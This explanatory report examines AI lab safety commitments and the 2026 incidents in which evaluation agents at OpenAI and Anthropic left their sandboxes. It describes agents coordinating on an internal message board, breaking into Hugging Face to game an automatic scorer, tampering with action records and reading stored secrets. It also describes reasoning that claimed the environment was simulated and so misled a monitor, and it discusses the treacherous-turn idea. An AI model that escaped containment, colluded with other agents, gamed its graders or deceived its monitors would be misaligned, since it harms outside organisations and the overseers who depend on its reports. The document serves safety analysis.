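
OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to its expert testers' views, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception, as a reason to stop a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track general progress than to block particular releases. This was a significant gap for a company worried about misaligned AI, and the flattery revealed it while doing fairly little harm.

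### The four-year aim in 2026

The deadline in the Superalignment plan is July 2027. In January 2026, Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looked solvable. He had seen worrying signs in the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on tests of its code. He remained optimistic, but told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that people still had to do the work.

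*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an informal assessment from March 2026, reaches a similar view. It argues that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but that this improvement has not kept up with the growing stakes. If that is right, alignment research could make steady progress and still leave developers less safe than before.

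By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its aim more cautiously. In a post on its website, the company promised to keep seeking technical solutions to alignment and called for "extreme caution" because, it said, nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. The company has also given $7.5 million to a fund for outside alignment research, saying that no single organization can make AGI safe.

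OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher, but the one it hopes to have by March 2028 is for AI research in general, according to Fortune (2026). It could work on alignment, as Leike and Sutskever intended, or on making models more capable. OpenAI would have to divide computing power between the two, and in 2023 and 2024 its alignment researchers usually lost arguments over how much they should get.

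## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI announced its four-year alignment plan in July 2023, it did not say when it would hold back new models if safety work fell behind. Less than three months later, Anthropic (2023) promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. Anthropic revised the policy three times as its models improved, then dropped the promise in the fourth revision, in February 2026.

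### How the 2023 version worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program, for example, was ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

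Each level came with safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at great expense. It could release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously useful help with an attack and failed. If tests showed that a model was close to ASL-3 before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

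Because testers can't examine a model continuously, Anthropic added a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. Suppose it expected danger at 600 units, so the warning was set at 100. A model that passes a test at 99 units is tested again at about 396, which triggers the warning before the model reaches 600. But if the danger actually begins at 300, the model will have reached it before the next test.

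Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It would consider substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

### What Anthropic was counting on

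In September 2023, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 rules to start limiting it within "the next year or two". It forecast the date well, activating ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. It was much vaguer about ASL-4. The promise to pause also covered that level's safeguards, which nobody had designed. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and guessed that the security would take new research and several years of planning.

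More than two years later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, in what it called a "race to the top". It had also hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Although this account is retrospective, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's earlier statement on the British government's proposals, already expresses the hope of a race to the top.

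OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union began to require such frameworks. But the US federal government shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic concluded that safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic never said how likely it thought any of this was, so nobody can score its hopes as forecasts.

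### Revisions as the thresholds came closer

| Version | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research; written reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Sixfold margin; tests every three months (now six); early self-copying ability as a trigger for ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping states develop weapons | Promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
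| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Protection of weights against insiders with access to them |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, safety roadmaps and a threshold for sabotage by AI | Promise to pause; threshold for replacing a junior researcher; security against states as Anthropic's own commitment |

Some of the loosening corrected mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict a margin confidently. It also found that testing every three months had made its teams hurry. Both were reasonable grounds for a revision, but the first means that in 2023 Anthropic had relied on a precise safety margin it could not measure.

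Version 2.0 also included a clause saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected almost exactly this reasoning thirteen months earlier. It put the clause in a footnote and did not list it among the version's notable changes. Williams and Freund call it an "escape clause" that made all the commitments conditional in principle.

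OpenAI included a similar clause in the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's clause could take effect before a rival had released anything.

On 31 March 2025, weeks before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests before reaching ASL-3, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

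On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect model weights from "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to bypass the released model's safeguards than to get a stolen copy. This is plausible, although an insider who stole a model could also publish it for anyone to use.

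The timing of Anthropic's argument is more suspicious than the argument itself. Anthropic could have made the same case when it wrote the ASL-3 rules, but made it in the month when it had to comply with them. A company struggling to meet a standard would behave like this, but so would one whose engineers had found that a rule was badly drafted when they tried to apply it.

Something similar happened in 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus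 4.6, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

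Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But the delay will last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

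Anthropic does not promise to delay development when a careless rival is close behind. The race model in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that even a leader who knows the danger will cut safety in that situation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, how well the safeguards work, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit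 Trust, an external body that it consults on the policy, must approve the report. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding goals, and Anthropic intends to grade its progress on them publicly. One goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April 2026. But launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, so the roadmap can show steady progress while the safeguards remain unfinished.

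Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which slightly reduces Anthropic's control over how it is assessed. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

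The argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it and if its research does enough good to outweigh the danger of its own models. Any laboratory can believe this about itself. Suppose five laboratories each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, but all continue because each thinks its safety research removes 3. If each laboratory's research removes only 1 point, together they create a 5% risk. The risk would have been 4% if one had paused and zero if all had. Anthropic may be right about its own contribution, but its case for continuing depends on a flattering comparison with its rivals, and overplacement is a danger in such comparisons.

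Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Whenever Anthropic was unsure, it had adopted the stricter safeguards. Ambiguity was therefore a reason to drop the promise only if the next safeguards were too burdensome to adopt as a precaution.

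Anthropic's third reason is that some of those safeguards may be impossible for any company to provide alone. It cites the research organization RAND, which calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. But according to Williams and Freund, the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation corresponds to SL4, one level lower. The quotation doesn't show that SL4 is unachievable. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic had said that the safeguards it required, including security against states, were achievable with enough investment and planning.

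Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it in a separate essay. Williams and Freund report another argument for it, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Dropping the pause removes that incentive. Anthropic could also have removed it while keeping the promise, by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

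### The charge of commercial pressure

Several news reports explained the change more simply. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) says Anthropic was responding to competition and feared its old policy could hold it back in a growing market. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

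In the new policy, Anthropic warned that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research, not that it would lose sales. The two are hard to separate, because a company that wants to do research on the most capable models has to earn or raise the money to build them.

Others connected the change with a dispute over military use of Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that the announcement came the same day as news that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing the company to remove its restrictions on military use. Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract. However, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a source who said the timing was unrelated. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, because Anthropic published the rewritten policy with its first Risk Report and a roadmap,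 and could hardly have prepared all three in a day. The Pentagon was also asking for freer use of Claude, not for an end to the pause rule.

In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also says it had always paid too little attention to the harm present systems do. That criticism is about what the policy covered, and it would apply even if Anthropic had kept every promise in it.

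Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a breach of trust and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker rules without the new reports. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open retreat to a promise it would not have kept. They still fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Anthropic encouraged that belief in its statement on the British proposals, when it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

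### Misjudgement or pressure

In 2023, Anthropic was most clearly overconfident about the tests. It warned that the science was immature and its threat models were disputed, yet its system relied on testers to recognize a threshold and know how far away the danger was. It also promised to bear the cost of safeguards it could not yet describe. Its forecasts were mostly cautious, but its promise was much firmer than they justified.

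Competition explains the end of the pledge better than ambiguous tests or impossible safeguards do. Those problems might have justified new thresholds or different safeguards, but they don't explain why Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model only when it has a significant lead. Anthropic can't have overlooked careless rivals in 2023, because it discussed and rejected the excuse they would provide. However, it kept its existing protections and explained openly what it was giving up, which a company interested only in sales would have had less reason to do.

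Anthropic's internal records could show how much each cause contributed. The 2023 policy required the company to forecast, before each training run, what the model would be able to do and how likely it was to reach the next level. If those forecasts repeatedly predicted that models would reach the thresholds later than they did, the company misjudged its own progress. If the forecasts were accurate and Anthropic loosened a rule shortly before it expected to reach the threshold where that rule applied, pressure is the more likely cause. Its cost estimates for security against states would also help, especially if they barely changed between May 2025, when it called that security achievable, and February 2026.

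Anthropic paused some of its training in August 2026, so it can still stop without a binding rule, though stopping for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting years for better security. A stronger test would come if every rival adopted strict safeguards, because Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models until its own safeguards match theirs. If it kept that promise despite a large sacrifice, competition was probably the main obstacle in 2026. If it found a reason not to, coordination between laboratories would not be enough to make it wait.

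## The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules depend on tests of what each new model can do. In 2026 both companies learned that, during some of these tests, AI agents had got online and broken into other organizations' systems. The companies had believed the test environments were cut off from the internet, so the incidents allow an unusually direct comparison between a belief about a safeguard and what happened.

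The tests measured hacking ability. In the usual exercise, "capture the flag", testers hide secret text on a computer, and the model has to break in and find it. Testers switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model to hack, so that the results reflect the model's ability. The isolated test environment, or sandbox, is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

### From a note in May to an attack in July

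In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". Agents could reach an internal service for installing software, but not the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

The trouble began in training on 8 May when, according to the trade publication CyberScoop, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open. The agent looked for the files elsewhere but did not find them. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the internal service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

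| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
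| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and agents rebuild the board and get back online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

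The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Willison quotes METR's statement that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. If there were 30,000, about 4% used the board and just over 2% joined the attack. Some agents that found the board refused to join, writing in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

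The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the solutions, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

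### Why the warnings did not stop the test

The team that saw agents online in May had the most important information, but the leaders who handled the July investigation did not receive it. OpenAI says those leaders were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. They closed the known security holes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the crashed service. These fixes happened to erase the board but did not change the behaviour that had produced it, and the agents soon had another board.

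The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse because staff knew roughly what was happening. They had traced the alert to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network, and they still judged that the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI had also built monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its main training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had by then tuned the monitors to recognize this kind of behaviour. Even so, the failure does not quite fit the idea that dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards are finished, because OpenAI already had a useful safeguard and left it out of the tests that most needed it.

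The tests encouraged the behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the company let it work on each task for far longer than its public products could. During training, agents whose proper tools failed had sometimes earned rewards for getting round the rules. OpenAI found only afterwards, when it searched the records, that such attempts had become more common as training went on.

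OpenAI trusted a single barrier, the sandbox, enough to leave the monitors off, which looks like overconfidence about a safeguard. But it published no estimate of how likely the sandbox was to fail, and part of the problem was that the people in charge in July did not know what other employees had learned in May. A company can act as if it were certain even when none of its employees are. Training staff to state better probabilities would not have passed on the missing information.

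Responders to OpenAI's most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, staff had let the activity continue when they were unsure.

The evidence about what OpenAI knew in May and June comes largely from OpenAI itself. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and METR says it received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The outside evidence is therefore much better on the attack than on the missed warnings.

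### Whether the warnings look clear only in hindsight

People who read the calendar today know which alert came before a disaster, but the staff on duty did not. If a security team received 200 alerts a month and stopped a test for a day each time, it would never finish a test, and 199 of the stoppages might be unnecessary. Someone who later reads only the alert that mattered will not understand why a team would let a test continue.

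OpenAI says in its public summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report it says they "could have". The Next Web went further than either in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might have prevented the attack, but if OpenAI had only patched the holes and started again, as it did in July, the agents might have found others.

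The objection is a good reason not to blame staff for failing to foresee an attack on Hugging Face, but they did not need to foresee it to question whether the tests were safe. OpenAI was running these models without the usual safeguards because it assumed they were isolated. By late May one of its teams had seen that they were not, which removed the reason for thinking the tests safe.

Combining the warnings would also have made them much stronger. Suppose a single odd event implies a 5% chance of serious trouble, or odds of 1 to 19. If the events are independent, and the second and third are each five times as likely when there is serious trouble as when there is not, the second raises the odds to 5 to 19, or about 21%, and the third raises them to 25 to 19, or about 57%. OpenAI had a sighting in May, an alert in June and a crash in July. Someone who knew of all three should have been alarmed,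 even though a person who knew of only one could reasonably have stayed near 5%.

Stopping was also practical. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the same day it found signs that its models might have been online. It would be unfair to hold OpenAI's staff in June to the same standard, because Anthropic had just read about Hugging Face and knew what such signs could mean.

### Anthropic's open door

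Anthropic began its review only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to escape the test environment to reach those systems.

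An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and Anthropic says both could have checked it before the tests or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked in its first search, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. The company disclosed the January case on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

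The same contractor built the environments in all four cases, so the cases are weaker evidence of widespread carelessness than four unrelated failures would be. But they also show how one misunderstanding can recur in test after test. OpenAI's case came to light much sooner, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public.

In April, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". Believing that it had already dealt with the danger may have made the gap harder for Anthropic to see, although the company does not say so.

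In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 real systems then installed. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

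Anthropic had also taken some comfort in July from its newest model, an internal research version that stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. The company warned at the time against reading much into single cases. It later restarted the run many times from the point where the model had stopped, and the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of the attempts, which showed that the first result had been mostly luck.

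OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on monitoring agents' written reasoning, but another test suggests that this reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. Another monitor, which Anthropic built after the incidents to block attempted escapes, caught the behaviour reliably. Still, a laboratory that relies on one kind of monitor could repeat the mistake it made in trusting its sandbox.

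### Other companies and other incidents

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the problem was the model's behaviour, not a failure to contain it.

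There have probably been more incidents than are publicly known. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only after another company's became public, and it missed one in its first review. According to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

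### What a clean test can show

Both companies had run many tests before they learned of any harm, and it is tempting to treat such a record as proof of safety. How much it proves can be calculated. Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and it never leaves its sandbox. If the true failure rate were 1% per run, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate it would be smaller still. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

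A limit of 1% sounds reassuring until the agent runs more often:

| True failure rate per run | Chance of 300 clean runs | Chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the next 1,000 runs would contain about ten failures on average. The clean test does not rule out that rate, though it is also consistent with a rate of zero. The tester would be overconfident to conclude from the absence of failures so far that none will happen, especially before launching tens of thousands of agents.

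Anthropic's first review found harm in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would show no harm almost 99% of the time, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing harm at least once. But the rate was probably much higher in the runs where the connection was open. Checking the connection once would have taken far less work than doing 70,000 runs.

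The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. OpenAI intended its runs to be independent, but once agents could leave notes, each could use what the others discovered. A single failure in 30,000 runs can then turn into hundreds. To measure this, the 300-run test would have to include the message board, which nobody had planned for.

One model's clean record also does not show that the next model will be safe. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. The rate was 22% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5. It then fell to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions against reading the figures too precisely, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that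 concluded the exercise was fake were right. Still, anyone extrapolating from the two earlier models would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Running the old tests more times would not have helped, because they did not include this situation and so could not measure how often agents would fail in it.

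### A good record with weaker systems

Nick Bostrom described a more dangerous version of this mistake in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined decades in which self-driving vehicles and other AI systems have occasional accidents, which better AI prevents. People conclude that smarter systems are safer. Those who had predicted disaster look foolish, and industries come to depend on further progress. Developers then test a far more capable system in a sandbox, and it behaves perfectly.

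Bostrom argues that we should expect perfect behaviour at this stage whether or not the system is safe. A system with harmful goals that understood its position would cooperate while it was weak, since misbehaving would get it shut down or changed, and would act on those goals only once nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". If safe and unsafe systems both pass a test every time, even a thousand passes don't show which kind the developer has, although they will probably make the developer feel much more secure.

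The agents of 2026 behaved differently. They broke the rules during the tests, while their developers could still stop them, and they did so to complete the tasks they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had hidden its actions or had goals beyond its exercise. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records of their actions, but mainly to fool the scorer.

A simpler part of Bostrom's argument, that weak systems can have a good safety record because they are weak, fits the events better. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025, and its earliest known incident came eleven months later. An open internet connection does little harm if the model using it cannot break into anything. Anthropic drew much the same lesson in July when it wrote that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk, but that capable agents can be a substantial threat by themselves.

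Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a good record could never show a developer that a system was safe. One partial answer is to check that a test can catch a model known to be bad. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Their clean results mean more because the same test caught the cheating model. But the margin of error for the cheating model suggests it had only about 50 runs. If the others had as many each, the test rules out only failure rates above about 6%. The model trained to cheat also did so openly, which made it much easier to catch than one that behaves well whenever it might be in a test.

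## Training pauses and withheld models, August to November 2026

After the break-ins of the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had, by the end of November 2026, paused training, withheld a new model and put off building another. These decisions are evidence against the claim that pressure for results weakens safety work, because the companies gave up time, and probably money, while competing with each other and preparing to sell shares to the public. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the companies gave up and whether they acted before something went wrong.

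### What each company stopped

| Company | Date | What it stopped | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
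| Anthropic | Disclosed 31 August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got online | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour | Missed a planned October release |
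| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Main training of its next flagship model | Safeguards not yet good enough | At least six weeks |

OpenAI had already held back one model before August. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, then cut off access when the model failed in ways the company's tests had not caught.

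OpenAI announced a much larger pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the company cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and product work continued during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already promised in the framework to pause at the Critical level, so the company was partly keeping that promise.

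Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because a company can pause some environments and keep training its best model in others. But people who heard only the first statement would have thought Anthropic was operating as usual.

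OpenAI's September pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more. Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI gave the dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with other agents. OpenAI had disclosed those agents' behaviour just beforehand, which probably explains why the accounts differ.

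During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behaviour.

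Anthropic's last decision was to delay pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

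### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. It gave no total, but it did report that its new monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would need 1.2 units of computing for work that used to take 1, so it could do only about 83% as much. Over a year, that is like losing two months of the monitored work, while the August and September pauses together lasted 25 days. The comparison is rough, because neither pause stopped everything and the 20% applies only to work that OpenAI monitors. But it suggests that the lasting safeguards may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring.

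The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was a more visible sacrifice, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual conference for software developers. However, OpenAI may have had few chips to spare for a new model, and a company that can't serve everyone who wants its current model loses fewer sales by delaying the next one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers were using Astra so heavily.

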